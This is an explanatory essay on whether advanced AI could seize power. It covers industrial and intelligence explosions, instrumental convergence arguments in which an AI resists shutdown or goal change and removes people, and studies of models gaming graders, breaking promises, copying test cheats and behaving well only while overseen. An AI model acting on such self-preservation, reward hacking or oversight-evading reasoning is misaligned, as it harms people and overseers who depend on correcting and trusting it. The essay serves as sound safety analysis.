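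The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. As AI made analysis and computation easier, the bottleneck moved to running experiments and checking the results. Codreanu said in an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the tasks AI may not yet do well still limit discovery.

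OpenAI's data suggest the same thing. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's AI use. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

This evidence concerns today's AI in laboratories designed for a human pace of work. A growing backlog may also be temporary, since universities could move money and staff from analysis to experiments. The study therefore doesn't show that superintelligent AI could speed up science only slightly. But it does show a bottleneck at a modest level of automation, and some delays would remain however clever the researchers were, such as the five years a trial needs to measure whether patients survive that long.

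MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the rest. If laboratories were the bottleneck, people would have a strong incentive to build more. They also argue that average progress could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, because advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology would make up for it.

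The last reply works for average progress, but it doesn't do much to show that AI could overpower humanity, because a takeover may depend more on the slow physical fields than on the fast theoretical ones. A century of progress in mathematics might break some codes, but it would not produce any robots or missiles.

### Intelligence, technology and industrial explosions

MacAskill and Moorhouse separate three kinds of rapid growth that people often run together. (Forethought's division into software, AI-technology and full-stack explosions is a different one, since it concerns only the ways in which AI speeds up its own improvement.)

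| Explosion | What grows rapidly | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The ability of AI and the amount of research it can do | Chips, and ideas that get harder to find |
| Technology | Knowledge and inventions in many fields | Slow experiments and a shortage of equipment |
| Industrial | The number of factories, robots, power plants and chips | Human labour at first, later energy and materials |

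The second could follow from the first. In their model, a century of technological progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, so they consider a century in a decade more likely than not. The weak point is the allowance for experiments, which is a guess. Extra thinking doesn't make up for the wait if an invention can't advance without a slow physical test.

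An industrial explosion would also need robots that can do nearly all skilled manual work. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. Such robots could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots, and build factories and power plants, so industry would grow without waiting for human workers. Judging by how fast people already build factories and robots, MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months. They don't rule out faster growth later, since some living things reproduce in days.

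There is plenty of room for this growth. Humanity produces only about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would multiply humanity's energy production a hundredfold.

But the growth would start slowly enough for people to notice. Suppose robots run one-thousandth of the world's industry, and their output doubles every six months while the rest stays the same. Their output would take about five years to equal the rest. For most of that time, the robot factories would be a small and conspicuous part of the economy, and people could inspect, tax, disconnect or bomb them.

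People would also have to build the first capable robots. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared robots' general dexterity to an extremely drunk person's, though robots were improving fast. The remaining problems are control and cost. Aschenbrenner regards control as mostly a software problem that superintelligent AI would solve, and expects the need for robots to delay the effects of AI by a few years at most. He may be right about the software. Cost depends on mass production, which usually makes things cheaper but takes time. AI could speed it up by designing the robots and managing the people who make them.

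### What an AI would need to do without people

An AI that lost all human help today would soon stop running. Power stations need operators and fuel, and data centres need technicians to replace failed parts. To keep going indefinitely, it would need:

- robots skilled enough to run and repair the power supply and the data centres
- factories where robots can make more robots, including their motors, sensors and batteries
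- a way to replace worn-out chips, which means either its own chip industry or a stock large enough to last until it has one
- control of the mines, refineries and transport that supply all of these
- some means of protecting them from people who want to shut them down

Chips are probably the hardest item, because making the most advanced ones takes specialised machines and materials from many countries. But the AI would not need the best chips straight away. A large stock could keep it running for years, and it could manage for a while with older designs that are easier to make. Software that needed less computing power would make the stock go further. The AI would therefore need to reproduce a sizeable part of the world economy, but not all of it, before it stopped relying on people.

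Taking control requires less than this. Dictators have ruled for decades while depending completely on their subjects' labour, because the people who would like to stop working can't organise. An AI that controlled a government, or enough of an army, could likewise order people to keep its power stations running. But its position would be fragile. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators need a coalition of supporters who could abandon them, and that a loyal automated army would remove this check. Until an AI had such an army and the industry to supply it, soldiers could change sides, technicians could go on strike, and somebody could still turn off the power, as Turing suggested.

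## Why would a highly capable AI seek power over people?

An AI that could overpower humanity might have no reason to try. A strategist can use the same skill to build an empire or to end a war. The usual argument that a highly capable AI would seek power therefore also relies on two claims about motives: that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that power helps with most goals.

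In this debate, an AI "wants" something if it reliably chooses actions that it predicts will bring that thing about. It doesn't need feelings.

### Intelligence and goals

The first claim, which Bostrom (2012) calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could use that skill to cure diseases, count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom says "almost" because there are odd cases, such as a system with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

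If the orthogonality thesis is true, people can't rely on an AI becoming kind just because it is intelligent. But the thesis doesn't show that the AI is likely to be hostile. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers often show only that dangerous goals are possible and then treat them as probable. Developers don't pick goals at random, and Bostrom himself says that if they can reliably give an AI the goal they choose, we should expect it to pursue that goal.

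In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the argument for an AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that to escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider the wider situation. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the best means to a fixed goal.

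Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. As long as it considers only moves on the board, it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system capable of such thoughts could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

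AlphaGo+++ could probably understand moral reasons, but it might not act on them. It could predict exactly what a moral philosopher would say about robbing banks and still rank its plans only by the chance of winning. People usually give up a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about, and this program may have no other goal. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who argues this way must defend a controversial view, for example that no goal is better than any other, or that an agent can have moral insight without being moved to act on it.

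The risk argument requires only that engineers could build a capable planner that doesn't act on moral reasons, and Bostrom allows that such a system might not be fully rational. Müller and Cannon are right that we can't assume a superintelligence would keep a silly goal forever. But moral reflection might not protect people. Müller and Cannon see some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, although they don't advocate it.

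### From the digits of pi to the world's power stations

The second claim is instrumental convergence. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully, because they would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom finds misleading because it suggests an inner urge. An AI could do these things simply as a means to its goals, just as most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble.

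Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. His example of an AI that wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible shows how they follow:

1. If someone switches the AI off, it calculates no more digits, so it has a reason to prevent that.
2. If someone gives it a different goal, it will stop working on pi, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
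3. A better algorithm produces more digits on the same computer, so it has a reason to improve itself.
4. More computers produce more digits, and no number of computers is ever enough, so it has a reason to acquire chips, electricity and land without limit.
5. People use electricity and land, and they might switch it off, so it has a reason to remove them if it can do so cheaply.

The AI could behave well at first. While people supply its computers and can still stop it, doing useful work for them may be the best way to get more digits. Bostrom warns that its behaviour could change instantly once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating. Years of good conduct under human control would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave without that control.

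He also adds conditions that later summaries often omit. The benefits of acquiring resources have to outweigh the drawbacks, and an AI surrounded by rivals of similar power may face strategic considerations that nobody fully understands.

### Whether an AI needs an urge to dominate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that fears of AI takeover confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In humans, intelligence comes with a desire for status because humans evolved in groups where high rank helped people survive and have children, but an AI has no such history. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another.

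This is a good reply to anyone who imagines an AI with a tyrant's personality, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument. The pi calculator would take over power stations for their electricity, not for status. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even if nobody gave the robot a survival instinct, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because otherwise it couldn't fetch the coffee.

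In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun answered that designers could add safeguards to the robot's objective and would be very foolish not to. He may be right, but his answer depends on engineers being able to make the safeguards work, because an AI's lack of evolved instincts would not be enough to keep it from seeking power.

### A theorem about options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to find out whether the worry about power-seeking merely projects human instincts onto machines. They proved a result about agents that have no instincts at all, only a reward for each state they can be in. A simplified version uses a single choice:

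```
start ──┬── switch off ───── off
        │
        └── stay on ────┬─── room A
                        ├─── room B
                        └─── room C
```

The agent can stay forever in whichever of the four end states it reaches. Suppose these states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and a patient agent always goes to the state worth 4. In 6 of them, that state is "off", so the agent switches itself off, and in the other 18 it stays on. So three-quarters of the possible goals lead the agent to stay on, although none of them includes survival as such. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

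Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, V(s) is the most total reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. The power of the position with three rooms is 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such numbers.

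The general theorem concerns forks where one branch offers a copy of everything the other offers, and possibly more. Under certain conditions, at least as many goals are best served by the larger branch as by the smaller one. Turner and colleagues count goals by taking any set of rewards and shuffling it among the states in every possible way. A related result shows that in the game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it best for a patient player not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

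The result depends on counting every shuffle equally, but training may make some goals far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good goal. The agent in the model also makes perfect choices in a world it can observe completely. An agent that cared only about its next reward would gain nothing from the extra rooms. The theorem doesn't cover harm to people, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents of this kind would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

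### What the theorem leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help most people achieve their goals, and most people therefore try to get some, but very few would try to seize control of the world to get more. He writes that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for takeover requires that many AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the weaker claims that power would help AI systems achieve their goals and that they would try to get some.

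He also criticises the method of counting options. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 99 states and there are still three rooms, the agent would prefer to enter Dreamland under about 97% of the shuffled goals. If counting options predicted behaviour, engineers could therefore make an AI safe by adding enough sheep-counting states. If that sounds absurd because a clever agent would treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states behind a branch is a poor guide to what an agent will choose.

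His last objection is that shuffling values doesn't show which values are likely. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled a decent person's values among these four options, three-quarters of the results would favour a crime. That doesn't mean the person only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because the values people get from their upbringing aren't random.

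These objections show that the theorem can't be used to estimate how probable a power-seeking AI is, but they weaken the original argument less. The pi calculator has a reason to stay on because it needs a running computer to calculate, however many states each branch leads to. The comparison with upbringing also assumes that training gives AI decent values about as reliably as a good childhood gives them to people, which the two sides dispute.

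Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training. He grants that simple systems often learn the wrong goal. One system was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. But he expects language models to understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research, it refused. Its refusal shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do if it could act on its own plans.

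### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the convergence thesis more generally. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so there is a 50% chance that she would prefer gathering resources to leaving them alone.

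Gallow reaches a different conclusion from Bostrom partly because Sia can care about how a result is reached as well as the result itself. A Sia who loves calculating pi might hate to interrupt her calculations to conquer the world, even if conquest would let her calculate more digits later.

With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or lead to further choices. The third bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it can lead her to risk her life. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Many more of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play.

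A bias can also be too small to matter. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals.

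The weak point of Gallow's model is its assumption that an AI's desires are random. He recognises that no company wants such an AI, and grants the assumption only because Bostrom's argument seems to depend on it. Companies train AI to achieve results, such as a working program or a profitable business, and more computers and money help with most results. Convergence is therefore probably stronger for real systems than for Sia. But the same training makes these systems more likely to want what their developers want.

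*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. In Tarsney's model, where agents care about final outcomes, power helps with most goals. But this is often little help in predicting what an agent will do, because we can't tell which of two options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a laboratory gives more power than a newspaper to an agent that wants to find new drugs, but less to one that wants votes.

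The problem disappears when an agent can gain absolute power. With absolute power, it could bring about whatever outcome it likes best, so no other position would serve its goals better. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Few people or companies ever have that chance, but an intelligence explosion could give it to an AI if it left the AI far ahead of everyone else.

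### When taking everything pays

Even an AI that wants more power might not fight for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors. One reason is that a state may care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. But a completely selfish AI could also prefer peace, depending on its goal and on what it would lose by fighting.

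An AI that has to deliver a bottle of milk as quickly as possible would only lose time by taking over the dairy industry. But a limited goal doesn't always stop an AI from seeking power. Bostrom describes an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as the extra checks had no downside for it.

The chance of success also matters. Suppose an AI can either cooperate with people and keep a share of the world's resources, or attack, which destroys some of the resources and leaves the AI with either all of the rest or nothing. If cooperation offers the AI less than the share in the table, the AI would get more on average by attacking.

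| Situation | Chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Break-even share if twice the resources are twice as good | Break-even share if it takes four times the resources to be twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 50% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| AI far ahead | 95% | 5% | 90% | 86% |

An AI that gets less and less out of extra resources would accept a fifth of the world rather than fight people in an even contest. If it were almost certain to win, it would attack unless people gave it nearly everything. An AI that could get everything it wants with 1% of the world's resources would be better off accepting 1% in both cases, if it could trust people to leave it alone.

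Gains from cooperation also make peace more attractive. If the AI and people together produced twice as much as the AI could alone, the 40% in the table would fall to 20%. These gains are large while an AI depends on human technicians and factory workers, but they would shrink as robots took over the work. An intelligence explosion could therefore reduce both the AI's risk of losing and its need for people, which are two reasons for it to keep the peace.

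### Legal rights for AI

An AI might also attack because it doesn't trust people. If its owners can delete or retrain it at any time, it has little reason to believe a promise to leave it alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose legal rights for AI as a remedy. They argue that without such rights, people and a misaligned AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

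For example, suppose each side gets 3 points in a year of peace. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and its victim gets 0, and if both attack, they get 1 each. In a single year, attacking is better whatever the other side does. But if the relationship lasts ten years and the victim fights back from the second year on, the attacker gets 13 points instead of the 30 it would have got from peace.

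Salib and Goldstein want to give both humans and AIs a continuing reason to keep the peace by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then earn what it wants through many small trades, and both sides would have something to lose from a war. They think a right not to be switched off would help less on its own, because it wouldn't give both sides continuing gains from peace.

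The proposal could help with AI systems that have odd goals and limited power, but it doesn't solve the problem of an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If the attacker in the example wins so completely that the victim can never fight back, it might collect 4 points every year, or 40 in all, and a court could not make it pay damages. Property rights could also help an AI become that powerful by letting it buy computers and factories legally.

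### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The strongest claim comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will kill everyone, whatever its builders intend.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but supply almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things as loosely related to its training as sweeteners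 are to nutrition.

One argument is that healthy, free human beings are very unlikely to be the best way for an AI to get what it wants. The AI would want the matter and energy that people use, and would want to stop people from building a rival, because both would help it achieve its goals, a pattern called instrumental convergence. It would be capable enough to succeed. People would have only one attempt at preventing this, because they could not learn from a failure that killed them.

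*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that such arguments assume an intelligent agent maximises one overriding goal, while evolved agents such as humans have no such goal. A mixture of goals could make an AI less extreme, but it would protect people only if it included strong enough concern for them. Humans have many goals and have still destroyed the habitats of animals they had nothing against.

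Clara Collier's critical review in the magazine *Asterisk* focuses on the book's claim that people get only one attempt. She argues that this claim depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, which Yudkowsky defended at length in earlier work but the book hardly argues for. If AI improves gradually, developers can study the failures of systems too weak to kill everyone and correct their methods before stronger systems arrive.

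Yudkowsky and Soares think their argument holds even without a sudden jump in capability. However gradual the progress, some AI will be the first that could defeat humanity, and no earlier test can show for certain how an AI behaves when it has that option. This is true, but it doesn't make failure nearly certain. Engineers also send the first crew into space without a perfect rehearsal, and their earlier tests are more useful the more closely they match the conditions of the flight. If the last safely testable AI is only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, its behaviour is useful evidence, unless it is already hiding its aims. If an intelligence explosion puts years of progress between the two, the tests are much weaker evidence.

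## What would rapid self-improvement do to an AI's goals and to human oversight?

When AI systems build their successors, each system's goals depend partly on the systems before it. A misaligned AI could pass its flaws on, and an intelligence explosion would leave people little time to notice them. But AI could also do much of the work of finding and correcting such flaws. How an intelligence explosion affects the risk of takeover depends largely on whether AI corrects flaws faster than it spreads them.

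### How a flaw could pass to later systems

Suppose a company's AI writes the tests that its successor must pass in training. If the AI treats any code that passes a test as good code, it may write tests that broken code can pass, and the successor will learn the same habit. This can happen without anyone intending it, but Ord also warns of a deliberate version, in which a single misaligned AI corrupts every system that comes after it.

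In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo Research warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. However, a model that reasons this way is still far from being able to control what later models learn.

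Even a small risk in each generation can add up. Suppose each new system has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious hidden flaw, and all later systems inherit it. After eighteen generations, or about a year at twenty days each, there is a 30% chance that the latest system has such a flaw. If each generation also has a 50% chance of repairing an inherited flaw, the risk levels off at about 4%. These percentages are invented for illustration. The risk would stay that low only if whoever does the repairs wants to find the flaw, and a misaligned AI might not want to.

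Today's AI systems are not very good at correcting themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews attempts at self-improvement and concludes that most soon stop producing gains. Without outside feedback, models often fail to fix their own reasoning errors and sometimes make their answers worse. Models trained on earlier models' output can also deteriorate over several generations, which researchers call model collapse. A company would probably notice a loss of ability because its new models would score worse on tests, but it could miss a change in goals, which might not lower any score.

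### Less time and larger jumps

Ord expects self-improvement to speed up progress in AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research, decisions inside AI companies or society's response. Suppose a thorough safety review takes six weeks. A company that finishes a new model every six months can act on the review long before the next model is finished. If it finishes one every twenty days, it will have two newer models by the time the review is done.

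Ord also expects larger jumps in ability from one release to the next, which would leave fewer chances to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Such learning has mattered so far. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them.

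A company could require a person to approve every step, but Conitzer doubts that this would give people much control. He compares that person to a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges hesitate to overrule a simple program on a familiar question, engineers would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues for building an even more capable one.

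### AI that behaves well for its grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic program, scores the model's outputs. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes two problems that people often confuse, reward hacking and reward-seeking. A model is reward hacking if it gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. It is reward-seeking if it predicts what will score well and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may avoid cheating because it predicts that the grader would catch it, so its behaviour looks the same as an honest model's.

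To tell the difference, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

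| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The grader's influence also generally grew when the researchers tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

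The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. This is worrying for an intelligence explosion because such an AI would look increasingly trustworthy while people graded it accurately, but might stop behaving well once they could no longer follow what it did.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Safety training might also have changed the o3 results. But a company can't safely assume that it would, because a reward-seeking model could learn to pass the safety tests too. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results.

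Part of the difficulty is that training selects behaviour and can't select motives directly. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues mathematically that in a test environment where only the task counts, selection favours agents that pursue only the task, whatever other objectives their designers gave them.

The variety of training tasks may matter too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. If a model makes 1,000 practice attempts at the same task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If each attempt is at a different task, such a trick can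 earn a reward only once, but guessing what the grader will reward can work every time.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the tasks can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first. AI that automates research could produce new training tasks far faster than people can, so an intelligence explosion might strengthen the pressure toward reward-seeking. However, sincerely trying to do what the user asked also works on many tasks. Reward-seeking does better mainly where the grader rewards something the user didn't want, so better graders would help.

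### Cheating that spreads between agents

During an explosion, thousands of AI agents might work on the same successor and read one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when an agent cheats. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

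In the first experiment, only 7% of agents broke the rule when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

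Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, while it reached 30% without warnings.

Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may just learn a method that works from the record. The second explanation would explain why many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. The models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

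The habit of cheating did not pass easily to new agents. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent had only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. A company could therefore stop much of the spread by starting new agents with clean records. This would not be enough if the company also trained its next model on the accepted work, because training could make a temporary habit permanent. The experiments did not test the effect of such training, and cheating on a faulty test is much less serious than seizing power.

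AI agents have also misbehaved outside experiments. OpenAI's agents were involved in several incidents in 2026, and METR's president discussed the wider pattern in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

### AI labour for safety research

One case for optimism is that the AI labour used to speed up AI research can also make AI safer. If a company gained AI labour equivalent to 100,000 researchers and assigned a tenth of it to safety, it would have the equivalent of 10,000 extra safety researchers working around the clock. They could read every agent's records, search for security holes, and run millions of tests on a new model before anyone used it. The company could also stop improving its AI for a few months and put all of this labour into safety.

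The help would be uneven, because AI does best on questions with checkable answers, and many questions in alignment don't have them. A program can count how often a model lies in a test, but it can't easily establish whether the test would catch a model that lies only when the stakes are high. More labour might therefore improve AI's abilities faster than people's ability to judge its goals.

Conitzer has a more basic objection to fully automated alignment research. He calls it "a contradiction in terms", because building the AI that does it would be the last alignment work people did. If that AI had the wrong goals, people could not trust its research to correct them. He still thinks automated alignment research would be better than nothing if companies start an intelligence explosion anyway.

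His objection applies to full automation. A company could use an AI that is too weak to be dangerous to check a slightly stronger one, and have people verify the most important findings. This would let people correct the checker, but a company rushing through an intelligence explosion might not want to take the time.

### Why an AI might not build its successor

Peter Salib, who proposed property rights for AI with Goldstein, offers another reason for optimism in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that many AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. An AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same risk people do, which is that the new system may have different goals. If it can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, it risks losing its resources or being switched off.

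Suppose an AI expects to achieve 30% of what it wants if it doesn't build a successor. A successor with the same goals would achieve 90%, and one with different goals would achieve none of it. The AI should then build a successor only if the chance that it would share the AI's goals is above one in three. An AI that understood how unreliable today's alignment methods are might well refuse to build one.

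But if the company is about to replace the AI anyway, the AI may expect to achieve only 5% of what it wants by refusing to build a successor. It would then gain from building one if the chance that the successor shared its goals were above about 6%. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for an AI with a secure position than for one that its developers replace every few months.

The argument also assumes that the AI cares about what happens after its present task. A coding agent that cares only about finishing its work has no reason to refuse to build a successor, and today's agents readily help to build theirs. If an AI did refuse, the job might go to one that didn't. An AI could also solve the alignment problem for itself and build a successor that reliably shared its goals. It would then lose its reason to hold back, but people would be no safer, because they never chose those goals.

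### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, as of July 2026, misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Its reasons include that the models probably can't do much dangerous work in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misbehaviour. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is weakest as evidence if Claude itself is misaligned, which is the case that matters most.

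In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

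An AI that can't keep a plan secret or run for long without help is unlikely to take over, whatever its goals are. These limits are a good reason for calm while they last, but they don't show what the AI would do if it could take over, and every improvement in ability weakens them. An intelligence explosion could remove them within months, while the evidence about the AI's goals stayed as poor as before.

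The limits of AI models' abilities are already hard to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

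Reviews also take time. The October review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's assessment covered. At the rate METR measured, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 85% in that time. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a review that took equally long would miss as much progress as now takes more than two and a half years.

### Reporting, speed limits and pauses

A company that could run through five years of progress in six months could also choose not to. The paper by Chan and his co-authors, which GovAI summarises, proposes ways to make that choice possible:

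| Proposal | What it would allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving, and where AI makes important research decisions | Governments could see an explosion coming | Companies have reasons to keep the details secret |
| Place auditors inside AI companies | Outsiders could check the reports | Auditors need access, independence and reliable tests |
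| Limit how fast capabilities may grow | People would have time to test each system | Nobody has an agreed measure of capability |
| Monitor risky research and build in the option to shut it down | People could stop when they saw a warning sign | Somebody has to be willing to stop, and the AI must not control the switch |

Reporting is the easiest measure to introduce, and the others depend on it. Anthropic's cooperation with METR shows that a company can open its records to outsiders. But Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing from it. In METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed, the company redacted much of the evidence. A regulator would need to see such evidence even if the public did not.

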